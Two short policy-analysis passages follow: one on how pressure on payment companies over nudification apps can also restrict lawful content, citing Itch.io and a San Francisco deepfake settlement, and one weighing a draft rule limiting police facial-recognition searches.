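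Pressure on intermediaries tends to restrict lawful material too. In July 2025, after campaigners complained to payment companies about certain games, the online shop Itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including thousands that broke no law. Nudification apps have few lawful uses, but a cautious payment company that drops them might also drop an artist or a sex education site. Legal experts have warned that San Francisco's suit could lead to First Amendment challenges, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025).

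The draft rule would also give up some benefits of face searches. Police used them to identify some of the people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. The exception for violent crimes would allow a search for somebody who beat an officer, but not for somebody who only walked through the building. The exception also requires a judge's approval, which could take hours when a suspect is about to leave the city. A city could let police search first in an emergency and request approval within 48 hours, but officers would already have seen the name even if the judge refused.
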